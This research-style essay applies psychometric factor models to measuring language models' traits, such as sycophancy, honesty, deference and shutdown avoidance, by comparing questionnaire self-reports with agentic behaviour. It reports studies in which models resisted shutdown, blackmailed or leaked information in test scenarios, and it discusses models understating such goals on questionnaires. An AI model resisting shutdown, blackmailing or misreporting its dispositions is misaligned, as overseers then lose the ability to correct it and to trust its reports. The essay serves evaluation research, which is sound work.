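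The observed correlation falls short of the bound by .14, but chance can explain the shortfall. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −.36 to +.07, which includes zero, so the data do not rule out a single factor. A separate test found that self-reports were closer to the judges' ratings than to the humans' (p = .042), but this result would not be significant after correction for testing five factors. An earlier version of the paper did reject a single factor. Contreras then found that the scoring had not reversed the items with negative loadings, so each factor score mixed items running in opposite directions. Correcting the scoring weakened the evidence against a single factor.

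If the violation is real, self-reports and AI judges share something that human raters do not. Length, formatting and enthusiastic punctuation don't explain it, since controlling for them raises the correlation between self-reports and AI judges from .53 to .67. Contreras suggests that training may give language models a common representation of how a helpful assistant sounds. A researcher who validated the responsiveness scale only against AI judges would have thought it worked fairly well.

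The inequality test can only count against a single factor. Satisfying the inequality would not have established one, because three loadings can reproduce any three positive correlations that satisfy it for every pair.

### Which explanations remain

Contreras's data rule out random error as the main reason for the low correlation for guardedness. They nearly rule it out for responsiveness and boldness, whose correlations are still small after correction. For verbosity, noise in the human ratings could account for much of the gap. For deference, the reason is unclear because human raters and AI judges barely agreed about it.

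Self-reports and behaviour could differ because of a method effect or because they measure separate constructs. A habit of agreeing would be a method effect, and the pattern of the scoring key makes it a serious possibility. Language models could also have a stable way of presenting themselves that is separate from how they treat users. A third possibility, which fits the disagreement between statements and situations, is that the self-reports may reflect only a consistent way of answering one kind of question.

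### Broad traits and specific intentions

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap using questionnaires designed for people. They questioned twelve language models on self-regulation and the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They then used tasks to test the models' risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (going along with a user's opinion). About 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

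A rate of 24% is well above the 5% expected by chance at the usual threshold, so the questionnaires may carry some information about behaviour, though not the information a psychologist would expect. When Han and colleagues prompted language models to adopt an agreeable persona, self-rated agreeableness rose sharply but sycophancy did not change detectably.

The choice of questionnaire may partly explain why language models' self-reports predict their behaviour poorly. Even in people, broad traits predict particular actions poorly, with correlations rarely above .20. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the Big Five with a questionnaire about attitudes and intentions towards one specific behaviour. For example, the specific questionnaire asks whether a model intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, rather than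 whether it is cautious in general. The researchers tested each of eleven language models under about 54 combinations of settings and questionnaire versions, and correlated answers with behaviour within each model.

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour at .40 on average across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. The best Big Five traits predicted it at only .06 to .07. Including a test of implicit bias lowers the average for the specific questions to .25. On that test, language models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias showed more of it.

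When the questionnaire and the task are in the same conversation, though, a language model's input for the task includes its own answers, and the questions themselves may influence its behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the two in separate conversations.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
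| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 |

For sycophancy, the self-reports were fairly consistent between the two arrangements, with a correlation of .59, but the behaviour correlated at only −.02. The questionnaire had apparently been influencing the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Only two of the eleven language models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation between self-reports and behaviour when the conversations were separate.

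Specific questions therefore predict behaviour better than broad ones, but much of their advantage can come from asking the question and testing the behaviour in the same conversation. A researcher who asked a language model whether it intended to resist shutdown and then tested it in the same conversation would risk overestimating how well its self-reports predict its behaviour. The honesty result is the best evidence here that self-reports can sometimes predict behaviour in a separate conversation.

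### Whose behaviour a self-description fits

A self-description can predict a language model's behaviour without containing anything specific to that model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested for this with nine language models, running three of them both with and without reasoning. They used nine evaluations covering sycophancy, discrimination, tool misuse, lying under pressure and other conduct. Each evaluation has many conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is a school or university subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandoned a correct answer in that subject when a user pushed back. The researchers asked each model to predict its own rates and correlated the predictions with the measured rates across conditions.

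When the language models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions of their own behaviour correlated with their actual behaviour at .04. Showing them the exact test items raised the correlation to .24. Their answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour just as well, with a correlation of .28. The average of the other models' predictions about themselves correlated with a model's behaviour at .35.

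Blandfort and Pawar then compared each language model's predictions with the behaviour of every language model. The predictions correlated at .27 with the predictor's own behaviour and at .25 with the behaviour of the others. A language model's self-description should agree more with its own behaviour than with that of other models, so a difference of only .02 is a failure of discrimination between respondents rather than between traits.

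Suppose one language model resists shutdown in 10%, 20% and 30% of runs across three scenarios, and another in 60%, 70% and 80%. Each predicts that it will resist in 15%, 25% and 35%. Each model's predictions correlate perfectly with its behaviour, because both models have learned which scenarios provoke more resistance. But the predictions are identical, so we can't tell from them which model resists more.

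Contreras's correlations are calculated across language models, so knowledge that all the models share does not contribute to them. The .09 there and the .24 here therefore measure different things, and a correlation can be positive across conditions even when there is none across language models.

The failure means little where language models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in a test of knowledge was specific to the individual language model, compared with up to 97% in tests of whether agents follow company policy. Predictions made from the exact items also contained some self-specific information, since they still correlated with behaviour at .12 (interval .05 to .20) after controlling for the average behaviour of the other language models.

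On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, language models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

Self-reports can distinguish between respondents when the prompt specifies how they differ. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, had language models play 75 fictional characters and public figures. The personas' self-ratings correlated at .80 with their choices in scenarios and at .71 with ratings of their open-ended answers. A persona's behaviour also matched its own self-report better than it matched other personas' self-reports. In 68% of tests, different measures of the same personality facet agreed more than measures of different facets did.

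However, the respondents in that study are personas, and each persona's description was in the prompt for every measure. The results show that a language model can apply a description consistently, but not that it can describe how it behaves when it isn't given one.

### Goals and internal measures

No published multitrait-multimethod matrix appears to use language models' goals as its traits, or to include a measure taken from a model's internal activations. The traits in the matrices above are conversational habits, claims about experience and facets of personality, and their methods are all questionnaires, choices or ratings of text.

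The closest evidence on goals comes from one of Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations, a set of agentic scenarios that includes blackmail and leaking information. Self-reports based on a description correlated with behaviour across these scenarios at .19. Predictions from the exact opening material did no better, at .18, and the same question about AI agents in general gave .27. The language models' behaviour in newly generated scenarios of the same kind was a much better predictor, at .56. Even so, a high rate of blackmail would not establish that a model has a goal of avoiding shutdown.

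One obstacle to adding an internal measure is that outside researchers cannot examine the internals of proprietary language models, which, as Kocielnik and colleagues point out, make up most of their sample. Researchers could examine open-weight language models, whose learned numbers are public. There are many candidates, since Plisiecki and colleagues gave their questionnaire to 206 of these, although many are different sizes or training stages of the same language model.

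## Factor models that divide trait variance from method variance

Confirmatory factor analysis extends the single-factor test of Contreras's responsiveness scores to a whole matrix. The researcher specifies in advance which scores depend on which factors, works out the correlations this pattern implies, and compares them with the data. Contreras's five factors came from an exploratory analysis, which specifies no such pattern in advance. There is no published matrix of language models' goals to fit, so the fitted examples here concern people, except for one about language models' capabilities.

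### From loadings to correlations

Suppose the answers to four questions about shutdown depend on one factor, with loadings of .8, .7, .6 and .5, and have nothing else in common. If every score has a variance of 1, the squared loading is the share of a question's variance that the factor accounts for, which is 64% for the first question and 25% for the fourth. The rest is the residual, which is specific to that question. As before, the correlation between two questions is the product of their loadings, so it is .8 × .7 = .56 for the first two and .6 × .5 = .30 for the last two.

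In practice the researcher knows the correlations and uses a program to search for the loadings whose implied correlations come closest to them. Four scores give ten observed quantities (four variances and six covariances), and the factor model has eight parameters (four loadings and four residual variances). The difference, two, is the model's degrees of freedom.

Those two degrees of freedom make the factor model testable. A single factor implies, for example, that the correlation between questions 1 and 2 times the correlation between 3 and 4 equals the correlation between 1 and 3 times the correlation between 2 and 4. Here both products are .17. If questions 3 and 4 correlated at .60, perhaps because they share a phrase, the first product would double and no set of loadings could reproduce all six correlations. With only three questions, the model has as many parameters as observed quantities,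 so no degrees of freedom are left.

Researchers usually report several measures of fit:

- The chi-square test gives the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the factor model is correct. A low probability counts against the factor model.
- The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is the excess mismatch per degree of freedom, √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))], where N is the number of respondents. It is zero if χ² is smaller than df.
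- The comparative fit index (CFI) measures the improvement over a baseline in which no scores correlate.
- The standardized root mean square residual (SRMR) is roughly the typical difference between an observed and an implied correlation.

Geiser and colleagues use the conventional thresholds for a good fit: a chi-square probability of at least .05, an RMSEA of at most .05, a CFI of at least .95 and an SRMR of at most .05.

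### One trait factor and one method factor per score

To separate traits from methods, the researcher lets each score load on two factors:

score = (trait loading × trait) + (method loading × method) + residual

If the trait, the method and the residual are uncorrelated and the score has a variance of 1, the squared loadings divide up the variance:

1 = (trait loading)² + (method loading)² + residual variance

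In the invented method-bias case, 30% of the variance came from the goal, 50% from the method and 20% from random error. The trait loading is therefore √.30 = .55 and the method loading √.50 = .71. The correlation between two scores is the sum of two products:

(trait loadings × correlation between the traits) + (method loadings × correlation between the methods)

Two questionnaires on unrelated goals share only their method, so their scores correlate at the product of their method loadings, .71 × .71 = .50, as in the matrix for that case.

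The equation assumes that traits are uncorrelated with methods. Eid (2000), in *A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions*, calls it an open question when this assumption is reasonable. It is doubtful for goals, because a language model with a strong goal of avoiding shutdown may have more reason to deny having that goal on a questionnaire. The questionnaire's bias would then depend on the goal being measured.

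### Four ways to represent method effects

Measuring three goals with three methods gives nine scores, which have 9 × 10 / 2 = 45 variances and covariances. The four main versions of the factor model all have three correlated trait factors but differ in how they represent methods.

| Version | Method effects | Parameters | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated methods | Three method factors, free to correlate | 9 trait loadings + 9 method loadings + 9 residual variances + 3 trait correlations + 3 method correlations = 33 | 12 |
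| Uncorrelated methods | Three method factors with correlations fixed at zero | 9 + 9 + 9 + 3 = 30 | 15 |
| Correlated uniquenesses | No method factors; residuals ("uniquenesses") of scores from the same method may correlate | 9 trait loadings + 9 residual variances + 3 trait correlations + 9 residual covariances = 30 | 15 |
| One method factor fewer than methods | Two method factors, free to correlate; the third method is the reference | 9 trait loadings + 6 method loadings + 9 residual variances + 3 trait correlations + 1 method correlation = 28 | 17 |

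The correlated-methods version is the most general. It allows a probe to share the bias of the questionnaire answers it was trained on, which the uncorrelated-methods and correlated-uniqueness versions rule out.

The correlated-uniqueness version does not assume that a method has only one bias. For example, a tendency to agree and a tendency to appear safe can both affect a questionnaire, and each may affect different goals. However, Marsh and Bailey (1991), in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, point out that with three traits (here, goals) this version is equivalent to the uncorrelated-methods version whenever the solutions are well defined. Each method then has three residual covariances, which its three method loadings can reproduce exactly. With four goals, each method has six residual covariances but only four loadings, so a researcher needs at least four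 goals to test whether a method has a single bias.

The correlated-uniqueness version also leaves method variance in the residual, together with random error. In the method-bias case, the trait would account for .30 of a score's variance and the residual for .70. Treating the whole residual as noise would give a reliability of .30 when it is actually .80. Eid shows the same problem in a survey of 531 people about sunbathing. The estimated reliabilities ranged from .25 to .78 with correlated uniquenesses, and from .57 to .83 in a model with one fewer method factor than methods.

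### Why the most general version often fails

A factor model is identified if only one set of parameter values can produce a given set of correlations. The correlated-methods version is not identified when all the loadings on each factor are equal. Suppose we change the method-bias case so that the biases of every pair of methods correlate at .30. At least two solutions then fit the resulting matrix perfectly:

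| | Solution 1 | Solution 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from the trait | .30 | .45 |
| Variance from the method | .50 | .35 |
| Random error | .20 | .20 |
| Correlation between goals | 0 | .33 |
| Correlation between methods | .30 | 0 |

Both solutions imply correlations of .45 between measures of the same goal by different methods, .50 between measures of different goals by the same method, and .15 when both differ. In Solution 1 the goals are unrelated and the methods share a bias, while in Solution 2 the goals are related and the methods are independent. Infinitely many other solutions imply the same correlations, so more data cannot show which one is correct.

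Unequal loadings can make one solution fit best, but if the loadings differ only slightly, many other solutions fit almost as well. The program may then fail to converge, meaning it keeps adjusting the parameters without reaching a solution. It may also reach a solution with impossible values. For example, if it attributes .70 of a score's variance to the trait and .40 to the method, the residual variance has to be −.10.

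Marsh and Bailey measured how often this happens in 255 matrices from repeated surveys of 1,556 high-school boys, with the four survey waves as the methods, and in 180 matrices from simulated data. The correlated-methods version converged without impossible values for only 24% of the survey matrices and 22% of the simulated ones, compared with 99% and 96% for the correlated-uniqueness version. The correlated-methods version did better with large matrices and samples, and it worked on all three matrices that used seven traits, four waves and all 1,556 boys. With small matrices and small samples, it failed for every survey matrix and 90% of the simulated ones. It also failed in almost every simulation where a method had more than one bias, which is a realistic possibility for questionnaires given to language models.

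A factor model can fit well even when it is the wrong version. Geiser and colleagues simulated one trait measured by three methods, with three indicators per method and samples of 250 or 1,000, and fitted factor models to the data 864,000 times. The correlated-methods version failed to converge about 35% of the time, but when it converged, its fit was generally acceptable by every index, even though none of the data came from that structure. With 1,000 respondents, wrong versions usually passed even the chi-square test. The usual CFI threshold also rejected one correct factor model in 43% of samples of 250.

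Versions with a factor for every method also had a less visible problem. All the loadings on one method factor became statistically indistinguishable from zero. When a method factor collapses like this, the meaning of the trait factor changes. Geiser and colleagues cite a quality-of-life study in which the researchers dropped the mental health factor after it showed a negative variance. The "general" quality-of-life factor then became a mental health factor. If the questionnaire factor collapsed in a study of language models, the supposed goal factor would likewise represent whatever the questionnaire measured, including its bias.

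Marsh and colleagues describe the correlated-methods version as a gold standard in concept but not in practice, and report that experts disagree on what should replace it.

### Choosing a reference method

Using one method factor fewer than methods avoids the problem by defining the trait in advance. The researcher chooses one method as the reference, and the trait is whatever that method measures reliably. Eid writes the version with two equations:

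- reference method: score = trait + residual
- other methods: score = constant + (slope × trait) + (method loading × method factor) + residual

The method factor is the part of the repeatable score left over after predicting that score from the reference method, so it is uncorrelated with the trait used in the prediction. Eid proves that this version is identified with at least three traits and three methods, even if all the loadings are equal.

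When choices in agentic tasks are the reference, the shutdown trait is a language model's reliable tendency to avoid shutdown in those tasks. The questionnaire factor is over- or understatement, meaning how far the questionnaire score is above or below what that behaviour predicts. Suppose the repeatable parts of the two scores correlate at .375, as in the method-bias case. A language model whose tendency to avoid shutdown is 1 standard deviation above average should then have a questionnaire score .375 standard deviations above average. If its score is 1 standard deviation below average, the understatement is 1.375 standard deviations.

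Understatement here means reporting less of the goal than language models with similar behaviour usually report. If developers trained every language model to deny the goal equally, the denial would be included in the constant term and would not show up in the method factor.

Contreras's data on guardedness show that whether a language model counts as an understater depends heavily on how its expected score is predicted. Human ratings of behaviour barely predict the questionnaire scores, so the expected score is close to average for every model. Claude Opus 4.6 would count as a strong understater because its questionnaire score is very low. Llama 4 Maverick would hardly count as one, although raters found it far more guarded than its answers suggested. Eid's version formally requires a positive slope, so these data would not suit it, because the correlation was slightly negative.

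The choice of reference also changes the size of the trait component. In the method-bias case, the agentic score predicts .375² = 14% of the repeatable variance in the questionnaire score, a share Eid calls the consistency coefficient. In the correlated-methods version, the goal accounts for .30 / .80 = 38% of the same variance. The 14% is lower because the reference method's own bias counts as part of the trait. If ambiguous instructions in an agentic test lead language models to resist shutdown, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro, that resistance counts as part of the "goal".

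Model fit gives only limited help in choosing the reference method. Eid reanalysed data in which 80 managers were rated on administrative ability, feedback and consideration by themselves, their supervisors and their subordinates. Other researchers had struggled to fit the correlated-methods version to these data. With self-ratings as the reference, chi-square was 19.51 on 17 degrees of freedom (p = .30, RMSEA about .04). Chi-square rose to 23.68 with supervisor ratings as the reference and 24.73 with subordinate ratings, but neither value was high enough to reject the model.

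In *A Multilevel CFA-MTMM Model for Nested Structurally Different Methods*, Koch, Schultze and colleagues recommend using theory or earlier research to choose the most valid, reliable or outstanding method as the reference. Agentic behaviour is the natural reference for predicting what language models will do, provided the scenarios resemble the conditions in which people will use the models. A probe would be a poor choice until researchers have better evidence of what it measures.

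### Recovering effects specific to one goal and one method

With only one score for each combination of goal and method, none of the versions above can separate variance specific to that combination from random error. In the separate-constructs case, 5% of the variance came from the trait, 10% from the method and 20% from random error. The remaining 65% was specific to one goal under one method. The uncorrelated-methods version fits this matrix perfectly, with a trait loading of √.05 = .22, a method loading of √.10 = .32 and a residual variance of .85. Because the specific 65% affects only one score, it ends up in the residual with the random error, and a highly repeatable measure looks as if 85% of its variance is noise.

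Several indicators per combination solve this problem. If the researcher asks three questions about shutdown, the specific component affects all three, and they correlate at .05 + .10 + .65 = .80. The factor model can now separate the .65 from random error. The questions should differ in wording and detail, because the model would count anything that near-copies share, including an odd phrase, as part of the specific component.

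Nussbeck, Eid and Lischetzke (2006), in *Analysing multitrait–multimethod data with structural equation models for ordinal variables*, give an example in which 474 people rated their own usual mood and two acquaintances of each person rated it too. The traits were how pleasant, awake and calm the person usually felt, each measured with two adjectives. Self-rating was the reference method. The first acquaintance's rating of how "great" the person usually felt had a trait loading of .29 and a method loading of .84. Squaring these gives .08 for the part that self-ratings predict and .71 for the part specific to the acquaintance, which leaves .21 for error. The rating was therefore quite reliable, but only .08 / .79 = 11% of its repeatable variance was consistent with the self-rating. With one adjective per mood, the factor model could have separated from error only the part of the .71 that carried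 over to the other moods.

With several indicators, a model can give each goal its own questionnaire factor, and the correlations between these factors show how far the method effect generalizes across goals. Nussbeck and colleagues report that in studies of people such correlations are typically far from 1. For example, a rater who overestimates how cheerful someone is does not necessarily overestimate how calm they are.

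These trait-specific factors also make the reference-method version more flexible. With one score per trait-method combination, the model assumes that the questionnaire's departure from behaviour is uncorrelated with every trait. That assumption fails in the method-bias case. The agentic scores for shutdown and deference have a covariance of .50 because they share a bias, so the single-score model would imply a correlation of .375 × .50 = .19 between the shutdown questionnaire and agentic deference, when the true value is zero. Nussbeck and colleagues describe a multiple-indicator version that removes this conflict by letting the method factor for one trait correlate with another trait.

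Applying this version to the three invented cases, with agentic tasks as the reference, gives the following results for a questionnaire item.

| | Noise | Method bias | Separate constructs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance predicted by agentic behaviour | .26 | .11 | .00 |
| Variance specific to the questionnaire | .04 | .69 | .80 |
| Random error | .70 | .20 | .20 |
| Correlation between the questionnaire factors for shutdown and deference | Too little variance to interpret | .83 | .13 |

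Method bias and separate constructs both produce a large questionnaire factor, but the last row distinguishes them. Under method bias, a language model that understates its shutdown avoidance also tends to understate its deference, so the two questionnaire factors correlate. The correlation is .83 rather than 1 because the agentic score measures each goal imperfectly, which leaves some of each goal's variance in its questionnaire factor.

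### Interchangeable and structurally different methods

Eid, Nussbeck and colleagues (2008), in *Structural equation modeling of multitrait-multimethod data*, argue that researchers should choose a version of the factor model according to the kind of methods they used, instead of trying several and keeping the one that fits best. Interchangeable methods are random draws from a larger set, such as human raters recruited from one pool, or ten paraphrases of a question if any other ten would have served equally well. Structurally different methods are fixed, and each may provide information that the others lack. A questionnaire and a probe are structurally different because they aren't draws from the same set.

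When methods are interchangeable, the trait factor represents what the whole set has in common, and there is no reason to choose one method as the reference. Geiser and colleagues use a version with uncorrelated method factors and the same loadings and intercepts (average scores at a given trait level) for every method. These equalities can be tested. If scores from one paraphrase depend on the trait much less than scores from the others, that paraphrase was probably not interchangeable with them. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the methods are interchangeable, because in the simulations the chi-square test reliably detected structurally different methods that had been modeled as interchangeable only when their method factors correlated at .80.

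Paraphrases seem closer to interchangeable than question formats are, judging by the results of Plisiecki and colleagues and of Contreras. So researchers should treat rated statements and choices between responses as different methods, even though both are questionnaires.

For structurally different methods, Eid and colleagues recommend the reference-method version. A study of goals would probably use both kinds of method. Questionnaires, agentic tasks and probes would be the structurally different methods. Within each, a sample of paraphrases, scenario variants or probe training sets would supply several indicators for each combination of goal and method. The researcher would then compare the questionnaires and probes with behaviour in the agentic tasks, which serves as the reference.

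Respondents can also come in clusters. Koch and colleagues consider schools in which one teacher rates every student in a class, and warn that ignoring the classes can seriously bias fit statistics, parameter estimates and standard errors. Language models are similarly clustered by developer. When the panel of AI judges also depends on the developer, as it did in Contreras's study, the ratings are clustered too.

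### Interpreting the fitted factors

A factor that fits well can still have the wrong label. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied factor models of language models' scores on capability benchmarks. Ordinary factor analysis produced a dominant factor that appeared to stand in for model size, measured by parameter count. Kearns then built a version in which size predicts capabilities and capabilities predict scores, which removed the dominant factor and improved fit on indices that penalize complexity.

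Researchers could likewise mistake greater capability for a general disposition when they use agentic measures of goals. Adding model size or benchmark scores as predictors of the factors would show how much of the pattern they explain. This matters most when agentic behaviour is the reference method, because the trait factor then includes that method's effects.

The decision table below assumes that each combination of goal and method has several differently worded indicators, that each indicator is run repeatedly, and that agentic behaviour is the reference method.

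| Fitted pattern | Best-supported explanation | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour predicts most of the repeatable questionnaire variance; residuals are large and shrink as runs accumulate | One construct with random error | Whether both methods share a bias |
| Large questionnaire factors that correlate strongly across unrelated goals | One construct with method effects, if behaviour still predicts some of the questionnaire score | Whether the shared part is a response habit or a broad disposition |
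| Large questionnaire factors that hardly correlate across goals; behaviour predicts almost nothing | Separate constructs, each reliably measured by its own method | Whether the specific part is a second goal or a bias trained into answers about one goal |
| Each question gives repeatable answers, but differently worded questions about the same goal hardly correlate | No stable construct behind that method | Whether better questions would reveal one |
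| No convergence, negative variances, or conclusions that change with a small change in the factor model | None | Whether the cause is too few respondents, too few indicators or the wrong version |

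## Bifactor models and the case for a general alignment factor

The dominant factor that Kearns traced to model size was a general factor, meaning that every indicator in the set loads on it. Some researchers have found a similar factor in tests of safe conduct, where language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. If a single disposition causes this pattern, one score might replace separate scores for honesty, deference and shutdown avoidance. Bifactor models estimate how much of the variance in a set of scores is explained by a general factor and how much by factors specific to smaller groups of indicators. The studies of language models below concern capabilities and safety behaviour, not goals.

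In a bifactor model, every indicator loads on the general factor and on one group factor:

indicator = (general loading × general factor) + (group loading × group factor) + residual

In a bifactor model, the general factor and the group factors are all uncorrelated. If there are nine scenarios, three each about honesty, deference and shutdown, the general factor is whatever all nine share, and the shutdown factor is whatever the three shutdown scenarios share beyond that. Groups can also be methods. If the nine indicators measured one goal by three methods, the general factor would represent the goal and the group factors would represent method effects.

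### Four structures for the same nine indicators

Suppose every general loading is .6 and every group loading is .5. The general factor then accounts for .36 of each indicator's variance, the group factor for .25 and the residual for .39. Indicators from the same group correlate at .36 + .25 = .61, and indicators from different groups at .36. At least four factor models could account for these correlations.

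| Factor model | What links indicators from different groups | Parameters | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | The single factor; there are no groups | 18 | 27 |
| Correlated factors | Correlations among the three group factors | 21 | 24 |
| Higher-order | A general factor that affects the group factors, and indicators only through them | 21 | 24 |
| Bifactor | A general factor that affects each indicator directly | 27 | 18 |

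The one-factor model fails because its best fit implies a correlation of about .42 between every pair of indicators, which is too low for pairs within a group and too high for pairs from different groups.

The other three fit perfectly. In the correlated-factor model, indicators load on their group factor at √.61 = .78, and the group factors correlate at .36 / .61 = .59. In the higher-order model, each group factor loads on a general factor at √.59 = .77, which produces those correlations. The general factor's effect on an indicator is .77 × .78 = .60, the same as in the bifactor model. But the correlated-factor model fits just as well without a general factor, so fit alone can't show that one exists.

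In a higher-order model, the ratio of general to group variance must be the same for every indicator in a group. A bifactor model lets this ratio vary, so one shutdown scenario can depend almost entirely on the general factor and another almost entirely on the shutdown factor. To allow this, the bifactor model has six more parameters.

### How much of a total score is general

A researcher who wanted a single alignment score would probably add up the nine indicators. The variance of the total has three parts:

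- general factor: (9 × .6)² = 29.16
- group factors: 3 × (3 × .5)² = 6.75
- residuals: 9 × .39 = 3.51

These sum to 39.42. Omega hierarchical is the share of the total score's variance that comes from the general factor, here 29.16 / 39.42 = .74. Omega total also includes the variance from the group factors, so it is higher, at 35.91 / 39.42 = .91.

Explained common variance is the general factor's share of the variance that all the factors together explain in the individual indicators. Here it is (9 × .36) / (9 × .36 + 9 × .25) = .59. The total score looks unitary because three-quarters of its variance comes from one source, but the other factors explain 41% of the common variance.

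The two indices differ because the general factor's effects add up across all nine indicators in the total score, while each group factor's effects add up across only three. The total can also hide the differences a researcher most wants to know about, because a language model that is high on the honesty factor and low on the shutdown factor can have the same total as one with the opposite profile.

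Two better-known statistics are even less informative about this. Cronbach's alpha, a common estimate of reliability based on the correlations between indicators, is .87 for these nine. With twelve indicators per group instead of three, alpha rises to .97, but explained common variance stays at .59. In principal component analysis, the first component is the weighted sum of the indicators with the largest variance. It accounts for 49% of the variance here and the next component for only 13%, although the general factor accounts for just 36%. The first component is larger than the general factor because it also includes some of the group and residual variance.

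Real questionnaires can show a wider gap. *Motor action observation evaluation questionnaire*, which tested a scale on people with and without chronic low back pain, reports an alpha of .85 and an omega total of .915, but an omega hierarchical of only .548 and an explained common variance of .441. *Italian Adaptation and Psychometric Validation of the Cardiac Distress Inventory* uses rules of thumb that treat a scale as essentially one-dimensional only if omega hierarchical is at least .80 and explained common variance is at least .70. The nine invented indicators fall below both thresholds.

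### Why a good fit proves little

Bifactor models usually fit better than their rivals, whether or not they are true. *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* reanalysed batteries of mental ability tests, and the bifactor model improved the fit in 164 of 166 comparisons. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* examines three possible reasons. A bifactor structure may have generated the scores, or fit indices may be biased towards bifactor models. The abilities may also affect one another directly, as a network, and a bifactor model happens to fit the resulting scores better than a higher-order model does.

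The extra loadings can also absorb correlations that have nothing to do with the groups. For example, *The Place of the Bifactor Model in Confirmatory Factor Analysis Investigations* fitted three factor models to a test of grammar and vocabulary. The bifactor model fit best, with a CFI of .896, compared with .833 for two correlated factors and .824 for one factor. But grammar and vocabulary correlated at .88 in the two-factor model, so there was little to separate. In the bifactor model, loadings on the grammar factor averaged .21 with a standard deviation of .25, so many grammar questions probably had loadings close to zero or negative.

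Results like this can change the meaning of the general factor. Psychologists have used bifactor models to look for a "P factor", a general liability to mental disorder. *On the Meaning of the "P Factor" in Symmetrical Bifactor Models* (Heinrich, Geiser and colleagues, 2021) argues that when group factors lose their variance or loadings turn negative, P no longer represents a general liability. The same problem occurs when method factors collapse in trait-method models.

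One remedy is to deliberately leave out one group factor. *Bifactor Models for Predicting Criteria by General and Specific Factors* explains that the group without its own factor then defines the general factor, just as a reference method defines the trait. The remaining group factors may correlate with each other.

Suppose honesty is the reference group for the nine indicators. The honesty scenarios then load on the "general" factor at .78, and the other six load at .36 / .78 = .46. This factor accounts for .21 of the variance in each shutdown scenario, compared with .36 in the ordinary bifactor model, and the shutdown factor accounts for another .40. The deference and shutdown factors correlate at .37 because they share something that honesty does not capture. This model and the correlated-factors model fit equally well. It provides no evidence of a general disposition, but its main factor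 can be clearly interpreted as honesty.

Removing a group factor also helps researchers predict something outside the test, such as how often a language model causes incidents in deployment. With equal loadings, the incident rate has one covariance with the indicators of each group, or three in all. The ordinary bifactor model explains these three covariances with four weights, one for the general factor and one for each group factor, so infinitely many sets of weights fit equally well. Removing one group factor leaves three weights, which the data determine.

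*Multi-Faceted Constructs in Abnormal Psychology* (Eid, 2020) describes research on symptoms of attention deficit and defiance. In that research, the ordinary bifactor model gave inconsistent results across different groups of raters, while the version with one factor removed gave consistent results.

Another remedy is to judge factor models by how well they predict new data, since a model that has only absorbed chance patterns should predict badly. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, did this for the capabilities of 65 language models. They fitted a modified bifactor model to 55 of them at a time and tested it on the other ten. Given a language model's answers to only 16 questions, it predicted average scores on 112 held-out tasks with a mean error below 7 percentage points, and it did better than a one-dimensional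 model. However, they let the additional factors form freely across tasks, so the result supports having more than one dimension but not any particular grouping of tasks.

Researchers can test the grouping by assigning the indicators to groups at random, keeping the group sizes the same, and fitting the bifactor model again. If it still fits nearly as well, most of its advantage in fit came from its flexibility.

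### Both checks on a capability leaderboard

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applied held-out prediction and shuffling to 4,287 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models by capability. The groups were the leaderboard's six benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and several kinds of reasoning. Because the benchmarks contain more than 20,000 questions, the researchers drew small random sets of them 400 times, fitted six factor models to each set and combined the results.

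They measured prediction by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a factor model predicts a higher chance of success for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score .5.

| Factor model | CFI with true groups | CFI with shuffled groups | AUC for held-out answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | .760 | No groups to shuffle | .915 |
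| Independent group factors | .344 | .113 | .953 |
| Correlated group factors | .804 | .779 | .731 |
| Higher-order | .803 | .778 | .938 |
| Bifactor | .843 | .797 | .954 |
| Bifactor with correlated group factors | .886 | .869 | .771 |

The most flexible factor model, in the last row, fits best but predicts poorly. Its CFI falls by only .017 when the groups are meaningless, so little of its fit comes from the benchmarks. The ordinary bifactor model does well on both fit and prediction, and Hardy and colleagues consider it the best supported of the six, though imperfect and prone to overfitting.

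Shuffling the groups shows how much of the bifactor model's advantage over the one-factor model is real. With the true groups, its CFI is .083 higher. With random groups it is still .037 higher, so almost half of the advantage does not come from the benchmarks. The difference between true and random groups is clearer in the RMSEA, which penalizes extra parameters more heavily. The bifactor model's RMSEA rises from .049 to .058 after shuffling, almost the same as the one-factor model's .059.

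Held-out prediction is weak evidence for the general factor, because independent group factors predict as well as the bifactor model (.953 and .954) even though they wrongly imply that the benchmarks are unrelated. A language model's score on the mathematics factor may be enough to predict its other mathematics answers. The evidence for a general factor comes from the correlations between benchmarks, which the independent factors cannot reproduce. The poor prediction from correlated factors is also hard to interpret. That model includes independent factors as a special case, so its low AUC may reflect unstable estimates as much as a wrong structure.

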